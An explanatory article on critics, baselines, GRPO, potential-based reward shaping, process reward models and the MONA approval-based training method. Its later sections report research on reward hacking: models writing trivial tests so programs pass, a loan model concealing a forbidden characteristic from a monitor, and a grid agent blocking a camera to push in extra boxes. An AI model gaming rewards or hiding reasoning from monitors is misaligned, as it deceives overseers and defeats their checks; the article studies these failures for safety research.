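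$$p(1-p)(0.8 - b) - (1-p)\,p\,(0.3 - b) = p(1-p)(0.8 - 0.3).$$

The baseline cancels out because the probabilities of A and B must add up to 1. Raising the probability of A lowers the probability of B by the same amount, so adding the same constant to both returns doesn't change the average update. Schulman and colleagues prove this for any baseline that depends only on what happened before the action.

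A bad baseline makes training noisier, as the table shows for the example with $p = 0.5$. The last column gives how many attempts must be averaged for the standard error to fall to half the size of the update, which is roughly when the update's direction becomes clear.

| Baseline | Average update | Standard deviation of one update | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 31 |
| 0.55 (correct value) | 0.125 | 0.22 | 12 |
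| 5 | 0.125 | 2.24 | 1,279 |

An error in a bootstrapped critic does more harm. Suppose the correct values are 0.8 after step A and 0.3 after step B, but the critic estimates 0.2 after A and 0.3 after B. If it values the starting state at 0.25, the estimated advantage is −0.05 for A and +0.05 for B, so the updates favor B, the worse step. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias more dangerous than noise, because more data doesn't average it away and the policy can settle on a poor solution.

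But attempts that start with A still run to the end, and 80% of them earn the reward. If each attempt moves the critic's estimate a tenth of the way toward its result, the estimate will on average be 0.26 after one attempt, 0.31 after two and 0.73 after twenty. It passes the figure for B almost at once, and the updates then reverse direction. If the policy stopped trying A before that happened, there would be no new results to correct the estimate.

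Training does not correct a wrong reward model in this way. Suppose the policy still truly succeeds 30% of the time after B, but the reward model gives full marks to 90% of the solutions it produces there because many of the wrong ones read well. The critic will learn a value of 0.9 for B, which correctly forecasts the reward. These are the same numbers as when the policy really had learned to succeed after B, and nothing inside training distinguishes the two cases. The policy shifts to B, and its true success rate falls from 55% toward 30% while the average reward rises.

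Catching the error requires information from outside the loop, such as new human comparisons or an answer key. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematical language model, describes continuing to train the reward model during the run on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

Shan and colleagues argue that value models resist reward hacking because their errors leave the training objective unchanged on average. This is true when the value model is used only as a baseline, but bootstrapping from it weakens the guarantee. Even a perfect value model doesn't protect against a reward model that the policy can exploit.

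### Where both sit in preference training

RLHF with PPO typically keeps four language models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. The critic usually has the same design as the reward model. *Le Critique* (2026) describes it as a copy of the language model with an output layer that gives one number. The reward model stays fixed during the run, but the critic keeps learning. The reward model gives its score at the last token, while the critic makes a forecast at every token.

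Leaving aside the KL penalty, the action value of the final token equals the reward model's score, because the answer is complete and there is no later reward to predict. If developers treat the whole answer as one action and score it once, the action value and the reward are the same function.

A value function and a reward model differ on partial answers. Take the earlier problem of finding the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. A policy might begin by noting that the last two digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 07, 49, 43, 01, so it needs the remainder when 2026 is divided by 4. This fails as a finished answer because it never gives the digits, but it is an excellent start for a policy that divides reliably and a less promising one for a policy that often makes division errors. A value function forecasts how well the given policy will do from that point, which a reward model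 trained on finished answers has not learned to do.

### Pretraining the value model

In RLHF, the critic learns from the scores of an already trained reward model. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* that this intermediate step is unnecessary because no new reward information arrives during policy training, so everything the critic learns about what people want was already in the original preference data. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), trains a value model directly on that data, freezes it and then trains only the policy.

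The "global value model" estimates $Q_\phi(\tau, s, a)$, where $\tau$ is a sample of the policy's answers to other questions. The sample is there to show what kind of policy will finish the answer. Training reduces the squared TD residual over the tokens of existing responses, where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and the next token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma\, Q_\phi(\tau, s', a') - Q_\phi(\tau, s, a)\big)^2\Big].$$

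The loss passes the final score backward, so the estimate at each earlier token becomes a prediction of that score. Policy training then uses the frozen estimates as advantages in PPO's update rule.

Huang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several models answer each prompt and every answer has a score. In one setting, they fine-tuned base models and split the data between fine-tuning, reward or value learning, and policy training. In the other, they started from ready-made instruction-following models and used an existing reward model to label the data for the value model. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests that also uses a language model as the grader.

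| Starting model | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned from base | Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 39.2 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 42.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 24.7 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 17.1 | 27.2 | 19.6 | 27.4 |

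DVPO did at least as well as PPO in every comparison, with a negligible lead on the fine-tuned 8B model and a clear lead on the instruction-following models. Huang and colleagues also report that it used 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time.

The information argument holds for human preferences, but a critic also has to learn about the policy. In the A/B example, a value model frozen at the start would keep rating A at 0.8 and B at 0.3 even after the policy had learned to succeed 90% of the time with B. An ordinary critic would update its estimates using the reward model's scores on new attempts. Huang and colleagues prove that the two routes give nearly the same policy updates when both sets of estimates are close to the current policy's true action values, but it is hard to keep them close as the policy changes.

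Huang and colleagues reply that rewards in open-ended tasks hardly depend on which policy wrote the answer. That is true of finished answers but not partial ones. They acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when the policy changes a lot. RLHF usually keeps the policy near its starting point, which may be why freezing the values did no visible harm here.

Freezing also prevents later rewards from correcting the model, as they would an ordinary critic. If the frozen model overrates a stock phrase, the policy will learn to use it, just as it would with a flawed reward model.

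Huang and colleagues' value model performed differently from a standard reward model trained on the same data. On RewardBench, with Llama 3 8B, the reward model did better on easy chat comparisons (95.5 against 88.3) and the value model did better on hard ones (67.5 against 58.5). The value model also beat PPO's critic at judging UltraFeedback responses, 68.1 to 60.6. But PPO trains its critic to predict the results of one policy, so a test on other models' answers measures something the critic wasn't trained to do.

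### Replacing the critic with a group average

GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Training it to be accurate at every token is also hard when the reward arrives only at the last one.

For a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO computes

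$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If one of four answers is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

The group's average reward estimates the value of the prompt, so GRPO still uses a value at the start of the answer. It has no estimates for later states, and every token in an answer receives the same advantage. In the A/B example, if an attempt starts with A but contains a later mistake, training makes both A and the mistake less probable. Over many attempts, A still becomes more probable because most attempts that start with it succeed, but training needs enough attempts for the successes to outweigh the failures.

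*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 answers per question and a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems in MATH, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the school problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek later used GRPO for a much larger general model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Le Critique* describes a wider shift to methods like GRPO, which often do better than PPO when the critic fits poorly.

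### When a learned critic still helps

Whether a critic is worth using depends largely on how many attempts go into each update. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy update rule but differed in how they estimated advantages. The tasks were simulated control problems, short math problems, and long jobs in which a model operates a computer through text commands.

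In math, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update. With 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On the computer jobs, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update. PPO with 128 attempts did as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, the methods tied, but GRPO used 18–29% less computation.

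Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely an update points in the ideal direction. For a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected cosine of the angle between the two is about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $\nu$ measures noise and $c$ is the best alignment that unlimited data could give. A critic can reduce $\nu$, but bootstrapping from imperfect forecasts lowers $c$. Larger batches remove the noise and leave the bias.

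Noise increases with task length. In simulations of a running robot, GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 actions to 200. For an unbiased method with 1,024 attempts per update, the corresponding cosines are about 0.94 and 0.45. This helps explain why GRPO needed more attempts to catch up with PPO on longer control tasks. On the longest robot task, it never overtook PPO. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that a group-based baseline matched or exceeded PPO on standard control benchmarks. That is compatible with these results if enough attempts run in parallel.

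In math, the language-model critics in these experiments had access to the reference answer and a solution, and on the computer tasks they had access to the grading tests. The policy had none of this material. Most open-ended requests have nothing equivalent, so many developers can't give their critics the same help. The computer-task experiments also had only one training run per condition.

*EVPO* (2026) finds that a critic's explained variance predicts whether the critic helps training. Explained variance is the share of the variation in results that the critic's forecasts account for. It is negative when the forecasts do worse than always guessing the average, and a negative value reliably indicated that the critic was hurting training.

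Shan and colleagues tried to build a better critic by letting it reason in words before giving a forecast from 0 to 10. Ordinary critics, which output a number directly, made similar errors at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning critics were more accurate at each size and improved as they grew. Given eight possible next segments of a solution, the reasoning critic picked the best one 33% of the time and the ordinary critic 20%. Random choice would pick it 12.5% of the time.

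The effect on the policy was smaller. Average accuracy over six math benchmarks was 50.2% with GRPO, 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 51.9% with the reasoning critic. The reasoning critic used about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO. Most of its gain over GRPO came from two of the six benchmarks, and GRPO did better on one of the others.

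## When someone rates a single step, is the rating a reward or a value?

A driving instructor who calls a turn good may mean that it was smooth (a reward), that it puts the learner on a fast route (an action value), or that it was better than the learner's usual turns (an advantage). People who rate the steps of a math solution or the moves of a robot seldom say which they mean, so the people who design the training have to choose an interpretation. The choice matters because training adds up rewards over an episode. A value already includes later rewards, so adding up values would count those rewards more than once.

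### Adding up forecasts

Suppose a rater marks each step of a solution with the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, and the program uses each mark as the reward for that step. Ten steps marked 0.8 add up to 8 and two such steps add up to 1.6, although both solutions are equally likely to be right. Even with a further reward of 1 for a right answer, a ten-step solution that fails gets more total reward (8) than a two-step solution that succeeds (2.6). The policy therefore learns to write more steps, even if every mark was an accurate forecast.

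Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a similar failure from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, collecting the reward again on every lap.

### Potential-based shaping

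The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It pays for changes in the forecast instead of the forecast itself. The designer picks a function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, that gives every state a number, and adds to the ordinary reward

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the potential rises toward the goal, the bicycle gains by approaching and loses the same amount by riding away. With $\gamma = 1$, a full circle earns nothing. Over a whole episode from $s_0$ to $s_N$, the added rewards come to

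$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ can't influence the policy's choices, since it is fixed before the policy acts.

The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ can change which action earns the most reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one action ends the episode with a reward of 0 in a state with potential 1,000, and another ends it with a reward of 100 in a state with potential 10. With $\gamma = 1$ and a starting potential of 0, shaping makes the first action worth 1,000 and the second 110, so the agent learns to prefer the worse action. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit, prevents this.

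In the math example, suppose the forecast starts at 0.55, rises to 0.8 after the first step, and stays there until the solution ends. The first step then gets a reward of +0.25, the middle steps get 0, and the last step gets +0.2 if the answer is right or −0.8 if it is wrong.

| Solution | Total if marks are rewards | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, right answer | 9.0 | 0.45 |
| Ten steps, wrong answer | 8.0 | −0.55 |
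| Two steps, right answer | 2.6 | 0.45 |
| Two steps, wrong answer | 1.6 | −0.55 |

The potential may depend on the state but not on the action. Ng and colleagues prove that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a bad policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. But the potential doesn't have to be accurate. Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of every policy in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so even a poor potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A good potential speeds up learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner whose initial value estimates come from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards.

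Shaping is also closely related to the critic's baseline. With $\gamma = 1$, the shaped rewards from step $t$ onward add up to the actual return minus $\Phi(s_t)$, which is the Monte Carlo advantage with $\Phi$ as the baseline. A bad potential, like a bad baseline, therefore only adds noise. Shaping has no effect in the usual form of GRPO, because every answer in a group starts from the same prompt and so has the same $\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

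Shaping doesn't repair a flawed reward model either, because it preserves whichever policy exploits the flaws best.

### Ratings from human trainers

Taking differences between ratings is right only if the ratings are forecasts rather than rewards, so it matters what people mean by them. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people train a Tetris program by sending it positive and negative signals while watching it play. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the move with the highest prediction. It didn't add the signals it expected for later moves, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer had already considered each move's consequences. They called the signal a reward, but their program used it as an action value.

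By its third game the program cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs that trained without a person. The trainers also needed little time. Instructions for a later study (Knox and Stone, 2009, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*) allowed about ten minutes for practice and about fifteen for the experiment.

The Tetris result shows that people's ratings were good enough for choosing moves. It can't show whether the ratings were action values or advantages. In a given position, the two differ by the same amount for every move, so a program that picks the highest-rated move would play identically with either. MONA, a more recent method, also trains each step on an overseer's forecast and leaves out later rewards, but does so for safety.

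MacGlashan and colleagues argued for the advantage reading in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They started from the observation, summarized in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), that people tend to praise a decision that improves on the learner's recent ones and criticize one that falls short of them. A trainer can therefore praise a beginner for an action that would earn an expert no response. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), replaces the critic's TD residual in an actor-critic method with the person's signal. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), trainers used it to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, behaviors such as navigating and following.

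In the earlier example with first steps A and B, a trainer of this kind would start by giving A +0.25 and B −0.25. Once the policy always picks A, the trainer's rating of A falls to zero. A reward model that has memorized the early ratings would keep giving A +0.25, even if B later became the better step.

If the trainer keeps rating actions relative to the current policy, adding the ratings together does little harm. The advantages of the actions a policy chooses average to zero in every state, so later ratings add nothing, on average, to an earlier action's credit. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* uses this fact to prove that a version of COACH that also applies later feedback to earlier actions still converges.

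### Preferences that reflect regret

In RLHF for robots and games, raters compare short clips. Researchers usually assume that raters prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out a problem with this assumption. If one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape, only the scrape lowers the reward within its clip. Partial return therefore favors the car that is about to crash.

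They proposed that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far a clip $\sigma$ falls short of the best possible decisions:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

The star means that the best possible policy makes all later choices. COACH's trainers, by contrast, compare an action with what the current policy would do.

To test this, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them to drive a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost 1 or 2. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret model predicted these choices with a loss of 0.57 (lower is better), against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with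 the same difference in reward, people still tended to choose the route that left the van better placed.

When there were few choices to learn from, rewards fitted with the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the other model, though both models did well with many. This evidence is from one simple task whose rewards the raters already knew. The result of each move was also certain, so regret equals the loss in prospects from the start of a clip to its end. The data therefore can't show whether raters judged the decisions or where the van ended up.

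Most training programs nevertheless assume that people choose by partial return, the sum of rewards over a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens if people choose by regret instead. The program fits a function whose sums over clips explain the choices. If those choices reflect regret, the function is the optimal advantage $A^*$, and the program then maximizes it as though it were a reward.

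Using an exact $A^*$ as the reward does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so a policy gets the highest possible total, 0, by always taking the best action. This is the same as potential-based shaping with $\Phi = V^*$.

A learned estimate is less safe because, like a reward model's scores, it has no fixed zero point when the compared clips are equally long. If the best actions score slightly above zero, a policy can loop forever and collect more each time, as the bicycle did. If they score below zero, the policy ends the episode as soon as it can. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds with simulated preferences, comparing this misuse with taking the action of highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and the sign of the best loop's total score predicted which would do better in 73 of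 them. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of each episode in the comparison data moved the zero point closer to where it should be, but not all the way.

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximize the score of each reply separately, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is one reward among many. If the score is an optimal advantage, choosing the highest-scoring reply at every turn is correct, and the training code doesn't need to change. That interpretation holds only if raters consider where the conversation is heading, and the delivery experiment gives no direct evidence that they do.

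The wording of the question also affects which preferences people express. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, reused the delivery task and gave three groups of nine people different questions. One group chose the path it preferred, another the path with "better immediate outcomes", and the third the path that reflected "better decision-making". Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices toward partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking about decision-making moved them toward regret, but the shift was not statistically significant.

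Showing each route's partial return or regret beside it had a much clearer effect in either direction, as did teaching people to calculate these quantities. When people then rated a different game, though, only the partial-return training carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people. They also note that untrained people's ratings in that game were already closer to regret than the trained group's were to partial return.

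### Process reward models

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a *process reward model* as a function that divides an answer into steps and gives each step a number. Under this definition, an ordinary outcome reward model is the special case in which the whole answer is one step. The definition doesn't specify what the number means, and developers have given it at least three meanings.

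People can label each step as correct or incorrect. Lightman and colleagues collected a large set of these labels, PRM800K, and used it to train a model to predict whether a step is correct (described by Zhong and colleagues). To avoid the cost of human labels, Math-Shepherd and related methods have a policy finish the solution many times from a given step. The fraction of attempts that reach the right answer is a Monte Carlo estimate of the step's action value. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur and colleagues, 2024) scores a step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes a second policy's chance of success.

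The table shows these scores for three successive steps in finding the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. The success rates are invented, and for simplicity the last two columns use the same policy.

| Step | Correct? | Success rate after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2026 is an even number" | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| "The last two digits repeat every four powers" | 1 | 0.80 | +0.25 |
| "2026 divided by 4 leaves remainder 3" | 0 | 0.10 | −0.70 |

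The first step is true but useless. Adding up correctness labels or success rates would reward the policy for repeating it, but adding up changes in success rate would not. The third step is false, but its success rate isn't zero because the policy sometimes corrects the error.

A second policy is useful when the one in training almost always fails, because its own success rate then barely changes, whatever it writes. A second policy that almost always succeeds would be no more informative. Using another policy's forecasts doesn't change which solutions are best, because the intermediate forecasts still cancel and the changes add up to the final result minus the second policy's success rate at the start. This holds only if the last score is the actual result. If a learned model supplies that score and gives a polished wrong answer 0.9, the final-potential problem that Grześ identified returns.

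*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls process reward models a direct application of potential-based shaping, with the fraction of valid steps as one possible potential. That is true only if training rewards each step by the change in potential and sets the final potential to zero. Suppose one approach succeeds 60% of the time with 30% of its steps valid, and another succeeds 40% of the time with 90% valid. If the final potential isn't set to zero, their average total rewards are 0.9 and 1.3, so training favors the second approach even though it fails more often.

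The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead defines a step's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. A step with probability 0.8 then gets a reward of −0.22, so ten such steps total −2.23 and two total −0.45. This reverses the earlier bias and favors short solutions. It makes sense if the aim is a solution with no errors, but it can make a policy less likely to write out a check that would have caught a mistake.

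### Reading a preference-trained model as a Q-function

DPO learns from comparisons of whole answers, but the policy it trains assigns a probability to every token. In *From r to Q\** (2024), Rafailov and colleagues showed that these probabilities contain a value for each step.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the best total obtainable from state $s$ onward, counting both the reward and the KL penalty. The formula for the best policy over whole answers also holds for single tokens, with the token's reward plus the value of the next state in place of the answer's score. Taking logarithms gives

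$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s, a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The right side is a shaped reward with $V^*$ as the potential. When we sum it over an answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the answer's score minus the value of the prompt. In the earlier example with two answers scoring 1.2 and 0.2, the best total was 0.92. Subtracting that from each score gives 0.28 and −0.72, the implicit rewards DPO assigned.

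Each token's implicit reward is therefore an advantage. If the penalty counts as part of the reward, the model's raw scores for the next token, multiplied by $\beta$, are action values (the $Q^*$ of the title) up to a constant shared by all tokens in that state. Knox and colleagues also concluded that preference training yields an optimal advantage, but they reasoned from how people choose. Rafailov and colleagues' result follows from the mathematics of the best policy and holds even if raters care only about finished answers.

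The equation is exact only for a policy that has fully optimized its objective. The comparisons constrain totals for whole answers, so a partly trained model can rank answers correctly and still credit the wrong tokens. Later methods use the same construction with answer keys instead of preferences. Zhong and colleagues describe work by Yuan, Cui and their co-authors that trains a model only on whether whole solutions are right and then computes a reward for each token from the model's probabilities, so no steps need to be labeled.

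### Step scores in recent training

Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 were cautious about using step scores as rewards. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models trained on continuation success rates are worse at spotting incorrect steps than language models acting as judges. This would make sense if success rates measure the chance of reaching a correct answer from a step, not whether the step itself is correct. Zhong and colleagues also report DeepSeek's conclusion that process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning the extra computation they require outweighs the benefit.

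*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a broader failure. The researchers divided solutions into steps in several ways, scored the steps with AI judges, rules and measures of the model's uncertainty, and tried both separate and combined rewards for reasoning and answers. None of these designs helped on either of the two datasets, at any of the three model sizes tested. Scores that looked plausible for linear algebra didn't suit logical inference. The result covers only deductive problems with checkable answers, where a reward for the final answer was already available.

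*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model that rewards plausible-looking steps can teach a policy to sound correct while becoming less reliable, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists process rewards as harder to hack than outcome rewards. Which is right depends on the comparison. A process reward can catch a lucky guess that an answer key would miss, but a learned step scorer also gives the policy many more judgments to exploit than a single check of the answer.

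Another approach is to add step scores to the advantage instead of the reward, as *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) does when training agents that act over many steps. Each step's score is added directly to that step's advantage. The scores come from a general-purpose model that returns probabilities and has no special training for the task. The paper cites evidence from ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions, that specially trained process reward models do worse than prompted language models on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

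Because each score affects only its own step, ten steps at 0.8 no longer add up to 8. If every available step in a state scores 0.8, the scores' effect on the policy update averages to zero, as a baseline's does. Differences between the scores still push the policy toward the steps the model scores higher. If the model wrongly scores a step higher, potential-based shaping would cancel the error by the end of the episode, but a score added directly to the advantage has no later term to offset it.

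## What changes when an overseer's foresight replaces the value function?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that come after it. Training can replace those later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The agent then learns a long plan only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. This can prevent some reward hacking that the overseer would never have noticed, but it also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

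### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) describes an agent called Arthur, who estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, whereas a goal-directed agent takes whatever action it expects to serve its goal. If deceiving customers would raise sales, an agent with the goal of raising sales has a reason to deceive them, but Arthur has one only if he expects Hugh to approve. By construction, no other procedure would choose actions that Hugh rates more highly, but his ratings can still be wrong.

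Knox and Stone's TAMER already chose moves by predicting how a human would rate them, but Christiano was looking for a safer alternative to agents that pursue goals.

### The MONA objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) and tested it at Google DeepMind. The optimization is myopic (short-sighted) because each step trains only on its own reward, but the approval is non-myopic because the overseer considers the future when rating the step. A step is usually much longer than a token. It might be one turn of a conversation or one complete program.

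The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return through at least two steps that work only in combination. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later exploit the lack of monitoring. Such strategies are hard to catch because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no human has seen before. Developers usually fix reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the problem, which fails when they can't tell that anything is wrong.

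The two objectives differ in one term:

$$\text{Ordinary RL:}\quad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] \Big)$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \Big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, the same as $r$ in the first line, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, which replaces the value term from the Bellman equation. The training program cuts each episode into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual policy update.

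Suppose an agent must write tests for a program and then write the program. A judge scores thorough tests 0.9 and easy tests 0.8. This score has a tenth of the weight given to the share of tests the program later passes. The program would pass 60% of the tests if they were thorough and all of them if they were easy.

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |
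| Later reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Total that ordinary RL compares | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| Reward that MONA compares when the agent writes tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With the same scores, ordinary RL favors the easy tests, while MONA favors the thorough ones. MONA also avoids the problem of adding up forecasts, because no step gets credit for the ratings of later steps.

MONA deliberately gives up the correction that a learned critic gets from later results. The overseer may change their mind after further thought, but their approval must not depend on what the action led to. The overseer's honest mistakes about useful steps can therefore last longer, but a hack that succeeds later can't raise the rating of the step that prepared it.

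### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the safety argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows from each action, state or reward to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward used to train that action.

Ordinary RL trains each action on all later rewards, which the action can affect through the states in between. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A theorem in the MONA paper shows that under MONA the incentive covers only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Writing easy tests still raises the program's later reward, but that reward is not used to train the choice of tests.

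The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look promising. It also describes what training rewards, not everything the trained model will do. Goals picked up in earlier training may lead a model to set up a hack that MONA never encouraged. A model may also take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look best to the overseer, and then be able to complete the rest. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, but they couldn't prove that myopic training rules them out.

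### Three experiments

In the first environment, test-driven development, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved short programming problems. It wrote ten tests for each problem, and another copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote a program and earned a reward based mainly on the share of its own tests that the program passed. Farquhar and colleagues trained it on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. They instructed the model to act like a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave room for improvement.

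The MONA paper reports ten runs of each method. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program would pass. It might, for example, test a counting function only on empty lists and then write a function that always returns 0. Ordinary RL earned a higher reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

Easy tests can be correct, so the podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why a model trained with MONA avoided them. Lindner thought that the model judging the tests probably also scored more comprehensive ones higher, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team hadn't tried a judge that rewarded correctness alone. With such a judge, MONA would give the trained model no reason to prefer either kind of test, and the result would depend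 on that model's existing habits. MONA removes the extra reward for preparing a hack, but something else has to make the model prefer the honest step.

The loan task tested whether a model would hide its reasoning from a monitor. The model summarized a loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The developers didn't want the model to use one of the applicant's personal characteristics, and a monitor penalized summaries that referred to it. In the artificial data, this characteristic predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best possible average reward without using the characteristic was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

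In five runs of each method, MONA reached roughly that limit and ordinary RL exceeded it. Both barely set off the monitor, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the characteristic in each application. MONA's performance hardly changed, but the ordinary RL model's performance dropped sharply, which shows that the characteristic was affecting that model's decisions even though the summaries never mentioned it.

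In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded the model for mentioning the characteristic. The model still left the characteristic out of its summaries and passed the information on indirectly. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. Hidden reasoning can therefore appear even when the model isn't penalized for reasoning openly.

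In Camera Dropbox, a simple 4-by-4 grid world that allowed longer episodes, an agent can push two boxes toward a hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box enter. The intended solution is to push in one box, but an agent that blocks the camera with a box can push in both and nearly double its reward.

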